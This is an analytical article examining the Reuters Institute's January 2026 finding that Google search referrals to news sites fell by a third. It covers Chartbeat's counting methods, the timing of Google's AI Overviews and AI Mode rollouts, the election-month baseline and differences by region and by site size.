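# The one-third fall in Google search referrals to news sites reported by the Reuters Institute in January 2026

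## The report, and how Google sends readers to news sites

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford, publishes a report each year on what news organisations expect from the months ahead. The 2026 edition, *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026*, reports that measured traffic from Google search to more than 2,500 sites was 33% lower in November 2025 than in November 2024. News executives surveyed for the report expect, on average, that traffic from search engines will fall by 43% over the next three years.

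The count covers referrals from Google alone over a single past year, while the survey question was about future traffic from search engines in general. The two are easy to confuse, and the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* gives them in consecutive sentences.

Nic Newman, a senior research associate at the institute and a digital media consultant, wrote the report. Oxford's research archive lists it as Newman (2026), *Journalism and technology trends and predictions 2026*, and dates it to 12 January 2026. Google helped pay for the report through the Google News Initiative, which funds and trains news organisations, though Google would presumably have preferred a smaller fall in referrals. The figure came from Chartbeat, a company that sells audience-measuring software to publishers.

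The report is meant as a forecast. Most of its nine chapters end with guesses about the coming year, and Newman warns readers that it contains much speculation. That warning applies to the 43%. The 33% is unusual in the report because it is a measurement, and it gets only one sentence and a pair of charts. Newman writes of the drop that it is "not clear how much of this is down to AI overviews", the AI-written summaries that Google now puts above many of its links.

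### From a search to a publisher's income

A Google search returns a page of results. Some are advertisements, which Google labels. The rest are organic search results, the unpaid links that Google's ranking systems choose and put in order. If someone clicks a link to a newspaper article, the browser usually passes along the address of the site where the click happened, and measuring software on the newspaper's site records a page view with Google as its source. That page view is called a referral. Clicks on links from other sites, such as Facebook and ChatGPT, also produce referrals. If the person leaves the results page without clicking through to any website, the search is called a zero-click search, and the newspaper's software records nothing.

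Publishers make money from referrals in two main ways, advertising and subscriptions. Advertisers pay roughly in proportion to how many people see their ads, so a site that loses a third of its search visitors loses roughly a third of the advertising income those visitors brought. Readers who arrive from Google may also run into a paywall or sign up for a newsletter, and a small share of them eventually subscribe. When those visits stop, the existing subscribers remain but fewer new ones join, so the damage appears later. In Newman's survey, 76% of publishers named subscription or membership as a revenue focus and 68% named display advertising.

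The number of referrals that a site gets from search is a product of three quantities:

referrals = searches × share of those searches that show a link to the site × click-through rate

The click-through rate is the share of a link's appearances that end in a click. Suppose a newspaper's links appear in a million Google searches a month and 5% of those appearances lead to a click, which makes 50,000 referrals. If the click-through rate falls to 3.35%, referrals drop by 33% to 33,500, even though people search as much as before and Google ranks the newspaper the same. Referrals would fall by almost the same amount if a ranking change removed the newspaper from a third of those searches, or if people ran a third fewer searches in a quiet year for news. Most of the disagreement over the 33% arises because the referral total alone doesn't show which of these changes caused the fall.

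### Search, Discover and Google News

Google also sends readers to news sites without a search. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) describes Google Discover as a feed in Google's mobile apps and in the Android operating system. Google picks articles it expects the user to like and shows them when the user opens the app or swipes across the phone's screen. Google News is a separate site and app that gathers headlines from many publishers for people looking for news.

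The 33% fall is for organic search only, the smaller of Google's two big channels to publishers. The other is Discover. According to the Reuters Institute, Google search sends publishers 500 times as many referrals as ChatGPT does, and search and Discover together send 1,300 times as many. Discover therefore accounts for about three-fifths of the combined referrals.

### What the AI features show, and why they could cost a click

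An AI Overview is a summary at or near the top of the results page, with the ordinary results below it. Gemini, Google's family of AI models, writes it from web pages that Google has indexed, and it includes links to the sources (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Overviews*). Google decides whether to show one for each search based on whether generative AI can be especially helpful, for example when someone wants a quick understanding of material from a range of sources (Google, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*). According to Newman, about 10% of US search results had an overview, and Google had largely kept them away from hard news. Publishers of weather, TV guides and horoscopes were more exposed.

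AI Overviews can reduce clicks in two ways. Someone who wants to know what time a programme starts can read it in the summary without clicking on a result. Someone who wants an article has to scroll past the summary to find it, and some people won't. The second problem has grown. In August 2026, *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* (Schwartz, 2026) described longer overviews that push the core results further down the page.

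Google has argued that AI Overviews benefit publishers. When the feature launched, Reid (2024) wrote in *Generative AI in Search* that a link inside an AI Overview gets more clicks than the same page would have got as a traditional listing for that query. Reid runs Google Search and has the data, so this may well be true. But it doesn't show whether publishers as a group benefit, because it covers only the pages that an overview links to, and Reid gave no figure for total clicks leaving the results page.

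A year later, Reid (2025) added in *AI in Search* that in big markets such as the US and India, people used Google over 10% more for the kinds of query that show overviews. Google found this by comparing people who saw overviews with people who did not, which is a decent way to test the question. But referrals depend on the number of searches multiplied by the click-through rate, so if searches rise by 10%, publishers still lose referrals when the click-through rate falls by more than about 9%.

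AI Mode, which has its own tab in Google Search, is a bigger change. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) says that it replaces the ranked list with a prose answer and supporting links, and that users can ask follow-up questions in the same session. Google calls the method behind it query fan-out. The system breaks a question into subtopics, runs many searches at once, and writes a single response from the results. According to Google's help page, the system occasionally has too little confidence in its answer and provides a set of web links instead.

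Fan-out is a problem for publishers because the software opens and compares pages, which readers used to do themselves. One answer might draw on ten articles without sending a visit to any of them. Readers also put their follow-up questions to AI Mode, when they might once have gone to another site. They can still click the links in the answer, and those clicks still count as referrals, but they have less reason to.

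### The rollout

The 33% compares one November with the next, so it matters a good deal what Google had switched on by the first of them.

Google began rolling out AI Overviews to everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024, after a trial with volunteers in Search Labs, its testing programme. Britain, India, Japan, Indonesia, Mexico and Brazil followed in August, according to Android Authority. On 28 October, *AI Overviews in Search are coming to more places around the world* (Venkatachary, 2024) announced an expansion to more than 100 countries and territories, starting that week.

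November 2024, the base month for the 33%, began four days later. By then American searchers had had AI Overviews for more than five months. Any referrals that American publishers had lost because of the launch were already missing from the base, and the fall that Chartbeat measured came on top of that loss. For the United States, the comparison is therefore not a before-and-after test of AI Overviews, though they could still have contributed to the fall by appearing on more searches as the year went on or by getting better at answering them.

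Google did launch AI Overviews in much of Europe within the year. *We're bringing the helpfulness of AI Overviews to more countries in Europe* (Budaraju, 2025) announced the feature for Germany, Italy, Spain, Poland and several of their neighbours on 25 March 2025. By 20 May, it was available in more than 200 countries and territories and more than 40 languages, according to *AI Overviews are now available in over 200 countries and territories* (Budaraju, 2025).

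On that same day in May, Google started opening AI Mode to all US users. Engadget's *Google is rolling out AI Mode to everyone in the US* (2025) dates the earlier testing to the start of March. Marini (2025), in *A closer look inside AI Mode*, still described the rollout as in progress on 5 June, so the safest date for the US launch is May to June 2025. Britain and India came next. Thurrott's *Google Expands AI Mode in Search to Over 180 New Countries* covers the large English-language expansion that followed, which HKU SPACE AI Hub's *AI Mode in Search gets new agentic features and expands globally* (2025) dates to 21 August. On 7 October, Budaraju (2025), in *AI Mode is now available in more languages and locations*, put the total at over 200 countries and territories, including many in Europe.

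Newman's report says AI Mode was available in 120 markets, which appears to be a mistake. Google's *Gemini 3 and Nano Banana Pro in Search* uses the figure "nearly 120 countries and territories" for the availability of one new model, Gemini 3, within AI Mode, in English and for paying subscribers. Newman mentions Gemini 3 in the same sentence as the 120 markets, so the report probably confuses the model's availability with that of AI Mode itself. By November 2025, AI Mode was available much more widely than the report suggests, although it had reached most of those countries only about three months earlier.

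Google did not offer AI Overviews or AI Mode in France until 22 July 2026. Three French publishers' associations, CPA, GESTE and SPIIL, complained in *Déploiement d'AI Overviews et AI Mode en France* (2026) that they learned of the launch at the same time as the public. Because neither feature was available in France from November 2024 to November 2025, the period of the 33% fall, any drop in French search traffic during that year would need another explanation.

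Google has expanded both features considerably since the report came out. At its developer conference in May 2026, it announced in *A new era for AI Search* that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users. It also let people worldwide ask a follow-up question from an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode, so the two features are now much less separate, even though AI Mode has its own tab. AI Overviews had over two billion monthly users by August, according to Rijo. In September, Google opened AI Mode's information monitoring to everyone, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Rolls Out AI Mode Info Monitoring To All Users Globally*. The tool tracks a subject, including on news sites, and sends the user a written update when something changes, so a person who follows a story this way may never search for it.

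Google has since given publishers a little control over its AI search features and some data about them. In June 2026 it began testing a setting that lets a site withdraw from AI Overviews and AI Mode, and it published the documentation on 20 July, according to PPC Land. The setting is in Search Console, Google's free tool that shows site owners how their pages perform in search. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), published on 3 June, announced separate counts of how often a site's links appear in the AI features. Google did not add separate counts of clicks until 1 December 2026, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*. During the year that the 33% fall covers, publishers could see their clicks from Google decline but could not use Search Console to distinguish clicks in AI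 Overviews from clicks on ordinary links.

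## The Chartbeat counts behind the one-third figure

Chartbeat counts page views with a short piece of JavaScript that publishers add to their pages. When someone opens an article, the browser runs the script, which sends small messages, called pings, to Chartbeat. The company registers a page view when the first ping arrives. It uses later pings, sent every 15 seconds, to measure how long the reader stayed and how far down the page they scrolled.

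The pings also carry the referrer, the address that the browser passes along from the page where the reader clicked. Chartbeat's *Tracking visitors referred by web push notifications* gives the example of a reader who clicks on a newspaper's Facebook post. The referrer is a Facebook address, so Chartbeat counts the page view as social traffic. If the reader then clicks on a second article on the newspaper's site, the referrer is the first article's address, and Chartbeat counts the second page view as internal.

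Someone who arrives from Google and reads four articles produces one search referral and three internal page views. The 33% is therefore a fall in arrivals from Google, and it excludes the other pages those readers would have opened, which publishers also lost. One person who clicks on three of a newspaper's links in Google's results adds three referrals, so the figure doesn't count people.

### Separating search from Google's other traffic

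Chartbeat counts clicks from every part of Google's results page as search. Its *Tips from the Chartcorps* describes a customer's question about Top Stories, the box of recent articles that Google shows for news-related searches. Staff found the address of Google's main site in a ping and concluded that these clicks count as Google Search. Links inside an AI Overview are on the same page, so clicks on them should count as search too. In that case, the 33% fall already accounts for any visits that the overviews sent.

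Google News visits are easy to exclude from the search count because, according to Google, they carry their own referrers. Discover visits are much harder to exclude. In February 2021, Google announced that Discover visits from the Chrome browser would carry the address of Google's main site, as those from the Google app already did (Google, 2021). After that change, visits from Discover and from search results could look identical in a publisher's software.

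Since March 2023, Chartbeat has estimated which visits Google would class as Discover by combining the referrer with the reader's browser and operating system, according to Chartbeat's *Introducing the Google Discover Referrer* (2023). The company did not re-sort older data, so its earlier search totals still include Discover visits. Digiday's *Referral traffic from Google Discover increases in 2024* (2024) dates the split between search and Discover in Chartbeat's published series to May 2023, which is probably why the longer of the Reuters Institute's two comparisons begins in that month.

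Beacon, another analytics service for publishers, warns that most tools recognise Discover mainly by its Android app, so Discover visits from iPhones and desktop computers get counted as search. Chartbeat uses more clues, but it probably counts some Discover visits as search too. The effect on the 33% figure would probably be small. If a tenth of the visits Chartbeat counted as search in November 2024 came from Discover, and these fell by 21%, as its Discover count did, then true search referrals fell by about 34%.

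A change in the error between 2024 and 2025 would matter more. If Chartbeat's rule had wrongly counted more search visits as Discover visits in 2025 than in 2024, the fall in search would be overstated. But those visits would also have raised the Discover count, and Discover fell as well. Search and Discover together lost between 21% and 33% of their visits, however the visits should be divided between them. If Discover's three-fifths share of the combined total applies to November 2025, the combined fall was about 26%.

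### Visits the script misses or misfiles

Some apps and websites don't pass on a referrer, so Chartbeat classifies those visits by the page where the reader landed. A visit to the homepage counts as direct, on the assumption that the reader typed the address or used a bookmark. If the page was an article with a long address, Chartbeat considers it highly unlikely that anyone typed it and files the visit under "Email, Apps, IMs", which publishers often call dark social. Chartbeat's *What is the Email, apps, IM referrer category* notes that Google Analytics groups these visits with direct traffic. A click from Google that lost its referrer would be counted as dark social instead of search.

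Few Google visits seem to reach publishers' sites without a referrer. MarTech's *Chartbeat Shines A Light On Dark Social, Finds Missing Mobile Referrers* describes a test site that Chartbeat built to find out which services pass on referrers. Google did so reliably, while Facebook's and Reddit's apps did so inconsistently. The test is old, though, and dark social (traffic with no identifiable source) has grown since. *US publishers see traffic boost for breaking news from Google Discover* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that it rose from 7% of traffic on Chartbeat's network to 10% by January 2026.

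John Saroff, Chartbeat's chief executive, sees the growth in dark social as a sign that other routes are filling the gap left by search. Some of that growth may instead be mislabelled search traffic, but not enough to explain the whole fall in search referrals. Search supplied about 15% of publishers' traffic in November 2024, according to the Chartbeat figures in Digiday, so losing a third of it removed about five percentage points. Dark social gained three. Even if every extra dark social visit were really a Google click, which is very unlikely, about two points of the fall would remain.

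Chartbeat's search count also misses visits that open in a publisher's own app. Chartbeat sorts app visits into only three categories (direct, internal and links), according to its *What is the Deep links, push alerts referrer*. Someone who taps a Google result and lands in the newspaper's app therefore counts under links. A publisher that persuaded its search visitors to install its app could see search referrals fall without losing any readers.

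Ordinary technical faults can also make Chartbeat undercount. On sites that still use its older installation code, the script waits for the whole page to load and misses readers who leave before then. Sites that load one article after another as the reader scrolls need extra code to count the later ones. Chartbeat's *Troubleshoot Pageview uniques discrepancies* treats a gap of up to about 15% between its numbers and another tool's as normal.

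The 15% is the difference between two tools' measurements of an audience's size, so it can't be compared with the 33% fall, which comes from Chartbeat's counts alone. If Chartbeat misses a tenth of a site's search visits every month, the site shows the same percentage fall as it would if none were missed. The error would affect the 33% figure only if it changed between the two Novembers, and across thousands of sites the changes would have to run mostly in one direction.

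### The panel and the correction

The worldwide figure pools 2,576 sites, of which 797 are in the United States and 1,031 in Europe, leaving 748 elsewhere. The regions refer to where the sites are, not where their readers are, so when someone in Manila clicks through to an American newspaper, the visit counts toward the US figure.

These numbers appear in the Reuters Institute's correction to the report. An earlier version had swapped the site counts printed under the worldwide and US charts, so readers would have thought that the worldwide result rested on fewer than 800 sites. The correction notice mentions no change to the percentages. Newman's summary still says "hundreds of news sites", which understates the size of the panel.

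The panel includes only sites whose owners use Chartbeat, so it is not a random sample. It leaves out newspapers that use other software and most of the forums, shops and hobby sites that compete with newspapers in Google's results. If Google had sent the missing clicks to Reddit instead, Chartbeat would have recorded the publishers' loss but not Reddit's gain.

Chartbeat also adds all the referrals together before calculating the percentage, so the biggest sites affect the result most. If one large site dropped from 10 million search referrals to 8 million, and a hundred small sites each dropped from 10,000 to 4,000, the pooled total would fall by 24%. That is close to the large site's 20%, even though almost every site in the group lost 60%. Something similar may be happening in the real data. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports Chartbeat figures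 in which search referrals fell over two years by 60% for small publishers and 22% for large ones.

The regional results also show the effect of the weighting.

| Period | Referrals from | Worldwide | US sites | European sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to November 2025 | Google search | −33% | −38% | −17% |
| November 2024 to November 2025 | Google Discover | −21% | −29% | −18% |
| November 2024 to November 2025 | All sources | −24% | −28% | −19% |
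| May 2023 to November 2025 | Google search | −21% | −22% | −17% |

Europe has the most sites in the panel and by far the mildest fall in search referrals, yet the worldwide figure is much closer to the American one. If regions were weighted by number of sites, the 748 sites elsewhere would have had to lose half their search referrals to bring the total to −33%. That is possible, but it seems more likely that American sites are larger and supply a much greater share of the clicks than their number would suggest, in which case the "global" fall is to a considerable extent an American one.

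### The choice of November 2024

The table gives two falls in search traffic for the same sites, 33% and 21%, depending on the starting month. Together, the two figures can be used to work out how traffic in November 2024 compared with traffic in May 2023.

Set worldwide search referrals in May 2023 at 100. By November 2025 they were 21% lower, at 79. Those same 79 were 33% below the level of November 2024, so:

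November 2024 = 79 ÷ (1 − 0.33) = 79 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 118

The same sum gives 78 ÷ 0.62, or about 126, for US sites, and 83 ÷ 0.83, or 100, for European ones.

| Google search referrals (May 2023 = 100) | Worldwide | US sites | European sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| November 2024 | 118 | 126 | 100 |
| November 2025 | 79 | 78 | 83 |

The published percentages are whole numbers, so the middle row is approximate. The worldwide figure could be from 116 to 120, and the US figure from 124 to 128. The calculation also assumes that both comparisons cover the same sites, as the single base under each chart implies.

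The one-third fall is measured from November 2024, when search traffic was higher than it had been in May 2023. Worldwide, the index dropped by 39 points, of which 18 reversed the earlier gain and 21 took publishers below their May 2023 level. At US sites, more than half of the drop reversed the earlier gain. The 33% figure is correct, and it is the relevant one for a publisher that hired staff based on its 2024 traffic, but it overstates how much search traffic publishers have lost since May 2023.

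The starting month also accounts for most of the gap between America and Europe. Referrals fell 38% in America and 17% in Europe when measured from November 2024, but 22% and 17% when measured from May 2023. American publishers had gained much more than European ones by the end of 2024, and any explanation of their larger losses in 2025 has to account for those earlier gains.

AI Overviews had already launched in the US when that gain occurred. The feature may have held the growth back, but if it reduced clicks to publishers, something else more than made up for the loss.

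### How much of the base was the election?

The obvious candidate is the US presidential election of 5 November 2024. Page views of election coverage on Chartbeat's network peaked at 414 million the day after the vote, 72% higher than in 2020, according to Chartbeat's *What we learned from a year's worth of election data* (2024). Those views came from all sources, not only Google, but people who want to know who is winning tend to search for it.

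The Discover figures fit this explanation. According to Tobitt, Discover referrals in November 2025 were 18% lower than in May 2023 worldwide, and 22% lower at US sites. The same calculation puts Discover at about 104 worldwide and 110 in the US in November 2024, so it had grown far less than search since May 2023. Two publishing executives told Digiday that Discover tends to favour softer, more lifestyle-focused articles. A rush of people looking for election news would therefore raise search referrals more than Discover referrals.

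But the election rush was short. A 26% rise in search referrals over a 30-day month equals nearly eight extra days of ordinary traffic. To gain that much in one week, US sites would have needed more than twice their normal search traffic on all seven days. Yet page views of election stories fell 65% the day after their peak, a much steeper fall than in 2020. Digiday's *News publishers didn't sustain a traffic bump* (2024) likewise found that publishers, which had kept their election-week audience in 2020, did not do so in 2024.

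December is a better test because it had no election. If the vote had greatly inflated the November base, the fall from December 2024 to December 2025 should have been clearly smaller, but it was 34%, according to the Chartbeat data in Axios. The test is imperfect because the aftermath of the vote may have kept people searching for news well into December 2024, and a Google core update, a broad change to how it ranks pages, reduced many publishers' visibility in December 2025. Still, the 34% fall makes it unlikely that one week in November produced most of the 33%.

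Suppose that 10% of search referrals in November 2024 existed only because of the election, which is a generous allowance for an event that lasted a few days. Without them, the worldwide fall would be 26% instead of 33%, and the American fall 31% instead of 38%. For the worldwide fall to be only the 21% recorded since May 2023, the election would have to account for about 15% of worldwide search referrals in November 2024.

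A quieter year for news explains even less of the fall. Average weekly page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios describes as normal and attributes partly to an off year for elections. Search referrals fell more than five times as much. The 2024 election probably made the headline figure somewhat bigger, but the fall is still large after any reasonable allowance for it.

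May 2023 also has problems as a starting point. News traffic varies with the seasons, so comparing May with November includes seasonal differences that a November-to-November comparison avoids. Chartbeat's series also first separated search from Discover in May 2023. If any of that month's data came from before the change, the search total would include Discover visits, and the fall since then would look larger than it was.

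### Why the European figure is less exposed

European sites had the same search traffic in November 2024 as in May 2023, within about a point, so the fall is 17% from either month. The US election therefore did not inflate the November 2024 baseline for Europe. This makes Europe's 17% the safest figure in the report for the change in search referrals in 2025, although it applies only to Europe and is half the headline figure.

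European search traffic was equal in the two months compared, but it could have risen and fallen back during the 18 months between them without changing the published figures.

At European sites, referrals from all sources fell by 19%, slightly more than referrals from search. Publishers there lost visits from search, Discover and other links at about the same rate. A general loss of interest in news or reluctance to click on links would explain that pattern as well as a change at Google would. At US sites, search referrals fell by ten percentage points more than referrals as a whole, which suggests a cause specific to search.

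The difference between the European and American figures doesn't isolate the effect of AI Overviews. The European figure averages over countries that got overviews partway through the period and others, such as France, that had none. American sites had overviews at both ends of the comparison, but an election fell at one end.

### What two months of pooled data can show

The Chartbeat figures are good evidence that a large group of publishers received far fewer visits from Google search in November 2025 than a year before. Chartbeat counted the visits to these sites rather than estimating them from a sample of readers, so sampling error does not explain the fall. The known faults in its method look too small, or too constant over time, to produce a fall of this size.

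The one-third figure compares only two months, so it doesn't show whether the fall was gradual or sudden. A decline of about 3% a month would end at −33% after a year, and so would eleven flat months followed by a collapse in November. A sudden drop would be a reason to look for a ranking change or a product launch in the weeks before it, while a slow decline would fit a feature that Google showed on more and more searches.

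A full monthly series would help show when referrals fell, but referral totals can't show whether people searched less, news sites appeared less often in the results, or users clicked on them less.

Newman left open how much of the fall was due to AI Overviews and called the evidence about current trends "mixed", since some publishers had lost a lot of search traffic and others had seen little change. The institute's *Digital News Report* repeated the worldwide and US percentages in June 2026 and again did not conclude that AI alone was responsible, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*.

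Google had mostly kept overviews away from hard news, so any losses they caused should be concentrated in publishers' weather pages and other utility content, with much smaller losses in political coverage. Chartbeat's totals combine all these pages.

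## What Chartbeat's other figures show

Five months before the Reuters Institute reported the one-third fall, Chartbeat figures seemed to show very little change in search traffic. *Publisher traffic sources* (Tobitt, 2025) examined 565 American and British news sites that had agreed to share their Chartbeat data for research. Search brought them 19.03% of their traffic in July 2025, about the same as in the preceding months and more than the 15.52% in January 2019. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025) reported that traffic from Google to publishers had been stable for years, and called this the first study to support Google's account.

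Both results can be right. The 19.03% includes Discover as well as organic search and, as a share of traffic, it doesn't show how many visits Google sent. Search Engine Roundtable warned about Discover but treated a stable share as stable traffic.

Discover had already overtaken search as the main source of Google traffic by then, according to Tobitt. In the same article, Tobitt reports that Google without Discover accounted for 96.2% of search traffic. This figure presumably excludes Discover from the total and compares Google only with Yahoo, Bing and other search engines, since otherwise Discover's share would be almost nothing.

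### A steady share of a smaller total

If a site gets 200 of its 1,000 page views from Google one year and 150 of 750 the next, Google's share stays at 20% even though page views from Google fall by a quarter.

The Reuters Institute's report gives shares of referrals for November 2025 as well as percentage falls, so the figures for the previous November can be estimated. Google search supplied 7.3% of referrals in November 2025 and Discover 13.0%, or 20.3% together. If total referrals that month are set at 100, and they had fallen 24% over the year, they stood at about 131.6 (100 ÷ 0.76) a year earlier. On the same scale, search, which fell 33%, stood at about 10.9 (7.3 ÷ 0.67), and Discover, which fell 21%, stood at about 16.5 (13.0 ÷ 0.79).

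| Referrals from | November 2024 | November 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | 10.9 | 7.3 | −33% |
| Google Discover | 16.5 | 13.0 | −21% |
| Search and Discover together | 27.4 | 20.3 | −26% |
| Everywhere else | 104.2 | 79.7 | −24% |
| All sources | 131.6 | 100 | −24% |

Google's combined share barely changed, from 20.8% (27.4 out of 131.6) to 20.3%. A chart of shares would therefore not show that the number of referrals from Google fell by 26%.

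The calculation assumes that the 7.3%, 13.0% and 24% figures all refer to the same total, but there is some reason to doubt this. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (March 2026) puts average weekly page views across its network at 7.64 billion in 2024 and 7.19 billion in 2025, a fall of about 6%. Chartbeat's *Audience Trends in the Age of AI* gives 7.3 billion for the last quarter of 2025. For that to be 24% lower than a year before, weekly page views would have had to be about 9.6 billion in late 2024, a quarter more than that year's average. An election might raise traffic that much for a week, but probably not for a whole month.

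So the 24% figure may leave out internal page views, or the sites in the Reuters Institute's panel may have done worse than the network as a whole. If total page views had fallen by only 6%, Google's share in November 2024 would have been 25.7%, and the drop to 20.3% would have been easy to see. The 26% fall in referrals holds in either case, because it depends only on how much search and Discover referrals each fell and on the ratio of search to Discover.

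### Was search the only thing falling?

In the table, referrals from other sources fell almost as fast as those from Google. Organic search accounts for about a ninth of all the referrals lost, and search and Discover together account for less than a quarter. A change to Google's results page can't directly explain fewer visits from Facebook or bookmarks. It could indirectly lower the total if that includes internal page views, since fewer readers arriving from Google would mean fewer clicks through to a second article.

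Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated*, published two months later, calls search the one channel that is "actually broken" and describes internal, social, direct and external traffic as stable over two years. That is hard to reconcile with the 24% fall in non-search traffic in the January table. The yearly averages deserve more weight than a comparison of two Novembers, because the first included a US presidential election. Search was probably more of an exception than the January table suggests, though part of Chartbeat's evidence that the other channels were stable is a chart of traffic shares, not volumes.

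Chartbeat describes the change as redistribution, with internal traffic and dark social growing to offset the decline. Internal traffic rose from about 38% of page views in 2024 to about 41% since November 2025.

These are shares again, so it is worth turning them back into page views. Taking 38% of 7.64 billion and 41% of 7.19 billion gives roughly 2.9 billion internal page views a week in both cases. Internal traffic hardly grew. Its share rose mainly because other traffic shrank. Page views that began somewhere outside the site went from about 4.7 billion a week to 4.2 billion, a fall of about a tenth, which is worse than the 6% that Chartbeat puts first. (The sum is rough, because it applies a share from the end of 2025 to the average for the year.)

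Dark social grew from about 535 million page views a week to perhaps 720 million, based on its January 2026 share of 10%. Some of that growth may be search clicks that lost their referrers. Search made up about 15% of traffic in November 2024 according to the Chartbeat figures in Digiday, but the table above implies only 8.3%. At the lower share, the network lost roughly 210 million search referrals a week, while dark social gained about 185 million. Mislabelled clicks could therefore explain much more of the fall than they could at the 15% share, though still not quite all of it, and only if people had not begun sharing more links by email or text message.

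Chartbeat had been even more positive in *Audience Trends in the Age of AI*, which said Google traffic had held steady for three years at about 20% of the total. It also reported that weekly page views rose 5% "year over year", from 7 billion in the second quarter of 2024 to 7.3 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. Those quarters are a year and a half apart, and the first was well below the 2024 average. Chartbeat sells tools for keeping readers on a site, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the audience is still there.

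### Small sites and large ones

The March report also broke down the fall in search traffic by site size. Axios, which got the data first, says the fall took place over the past two years.

| Size of site | Average daily page views | Change in search traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 to 10,000 | −60% |
| Medium | 10,000 to 100,000 | −47% |
| Large | More than 100,000 | −22% |

The last row seems inconsistent with the pooled figures. It shows that large sites lost only 22% of their search referrals in two years, but referrals across the network fell 34% in one year, from December 2024 to December 2025, and large sites supply most of the clicks in any pool.

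The rise in 2024 is enough to explain it. Search referrals to the Reuters Institute's panel were about 18% higher in November 2024 than in May 2023. Chartbeat's *Global audience insights from the third quarter of 2024* also reported that search traffic had increased across the world. If search referrals to large sites rose 18% in the first year and fell 34% in the second, they ended at:

1.18 × 0.66 ≈ 0.78

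Large publishers' search referrals ended the two years 22% below where they began. They rose in the first year and fell sharply in the second, so the two-year comparison understates the second year's fall. The 22% is closer to the 18% figure than one would expect, since the 18% covers a somewhat different period and includes sites of every size, but the two figures don't contradict each other.

The falls may instead cover one year, since Chartbeat's own chart labels them "YoY" (year over year). Chartbeat's report counts Discover as part of search, and Discover fell 16% from December 2024 to December 2025 (Axios gives 15%). Combining that with the 34% fall in organic search, weighted by their proportions the previous November, gives a one-year fall of about 23%, which is also close to the figure for large sites. If the label is right, small sites lost 60% of their search traffic in one year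 instead of two.

The 60% figure seems more likely to cover two years, because Axios got the figures directly from Chartbeat and the report uses data from January 2024 to February 2026. Still, the uncertainty is a good reason not to halve the figure and call it an annual rate.

The report doesn't specify when Chartbeat sorted the sites by size, which could also matter. If Chartbeat used traffic at the end of the period, a site that fell from 12,000 daily page views to 8,000 because Google sent fewer readers would count as small, and its loss would be included in the small sites' average. A site that grew from 8,000 to 12,000 would no longer count as small, so its gain would be left out. This would exaggerate the small sites' losses, though probably not by enough to turn 22% into 60%, because each size band is wide and most sites would stay in the one where they started.

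Chartbeat attributes the resilience of large publishers to brand recognition and direct relationships with readers. Brand recognition makes sense as an explanation for search traffic, since people who type a newspaper's name into Google are likely to click on that newspaper. Direct relationships are a less convincing explanation, because newsletters and loyal homepage visitors protect a publisher's total traffic but don't produce clicks on Google. Large and small sites may also publish different kinds of articles, or Google may have changed how it ranks them, and a breakdown by size can't distinguish between these explanations.

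Whatever the reason, the typical small publisher's Google search referrals fell by much more than the pooled 33%, so that figure is a poor guide for someone who runs a small site.

### The 40% fall to July 2026

Chartbeat's next major release, the 2026 Publisher Playbook, showed a steeper fall in September 2026. Abu-Fadel reported in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (2026) that Google search referrals to hundreds of publishers dropped 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, a decline twice as steep as the year before. Chartbeat says the Playbook uses two years of data. Southern reported in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (2026) that the fall in Discover also steepened, while direct, internal and dark social traffic grew.

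Half of 40% is 20%, so the two years together come to:

(1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.40) = 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48

For every 100 search referrals publishers received in July 2024, they received about 80 in July 2025 and 48 in July 2026, a loss of about 52% in two years. The second fall of 40% applies only to the 80 referrals that were left, so the two falls don't add up to a 60% loss. If "twice as steep" is rounded and the first fall was between 18% and 22%, a second fall of 40% still gives a two-year loss of between 51% and 53%.

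The fall was 20% in the year to July 2025 and 33% in the year to November 2025, even though the two periods share eight months. The November comparison starts later, in the month of the American election, and includes four more months of 2025, which seem to have been bad for referrals. *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* describes both Google search and Discover as declining "especially since the midpoint of 2025". The timing also helps explain the apparent contradiction over the 19.03%, which Chartbeat measured in July 2025, before the worst of the fall.

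The election effect that complicates the 33% figure can have little effect on the 40% figure. July 2025 was not an election month in the United States, and July 2026 had the final of the men's football World Cup, one of the events Chartbeat had expected to make 2026 a busy year. If anything, the news calendar should have made July 2026 look better than July 2025.

By Chartbeat's counts, search referrals fell further after November 2025, and the 40% fall in the year to July 2026 was faster than the 33% fall reported in January. The two percentages can't be multiplied to get a total, because both include the months from July to November 2025. The sites may also differ, as the September figure covers "hundreds of publishers" and the January one 2,576 sites.

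### Search share around the world

Chartbeat also publishes quarterly figures for the share of page views that come from search in ten regions. *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026) compares the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025. The last column below gives the change as a proportion of the earlier share.

| Region | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change in the share |
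|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 21% | 12% | −43% |
| Central Asia | 53% | 33% | −38% |
| Northern Europe | 19% | 13% | −32% |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 27% | 19% | −30% |
| Asia Pacific | 24% | 17% | −29% |
| Middle East | 36% | 27% | −25% |
| Southern Europe | 33% | 25% | −24% |
| Southeast Asia | 43% | 35% | −19% |
| Latin America | 27% | 23% | −15% |
| Africa | 41% | 46% | +12% |

North America's 43% is unrelated to the 43% that news executives expect. It is also a fall in a share, so it has all the problems of the August 2025 figure in reverse. Southern (2026) points out in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* that a lower share alone doesn't show that search sent fewer page views. PPC Land made the same point about the previous quarter.

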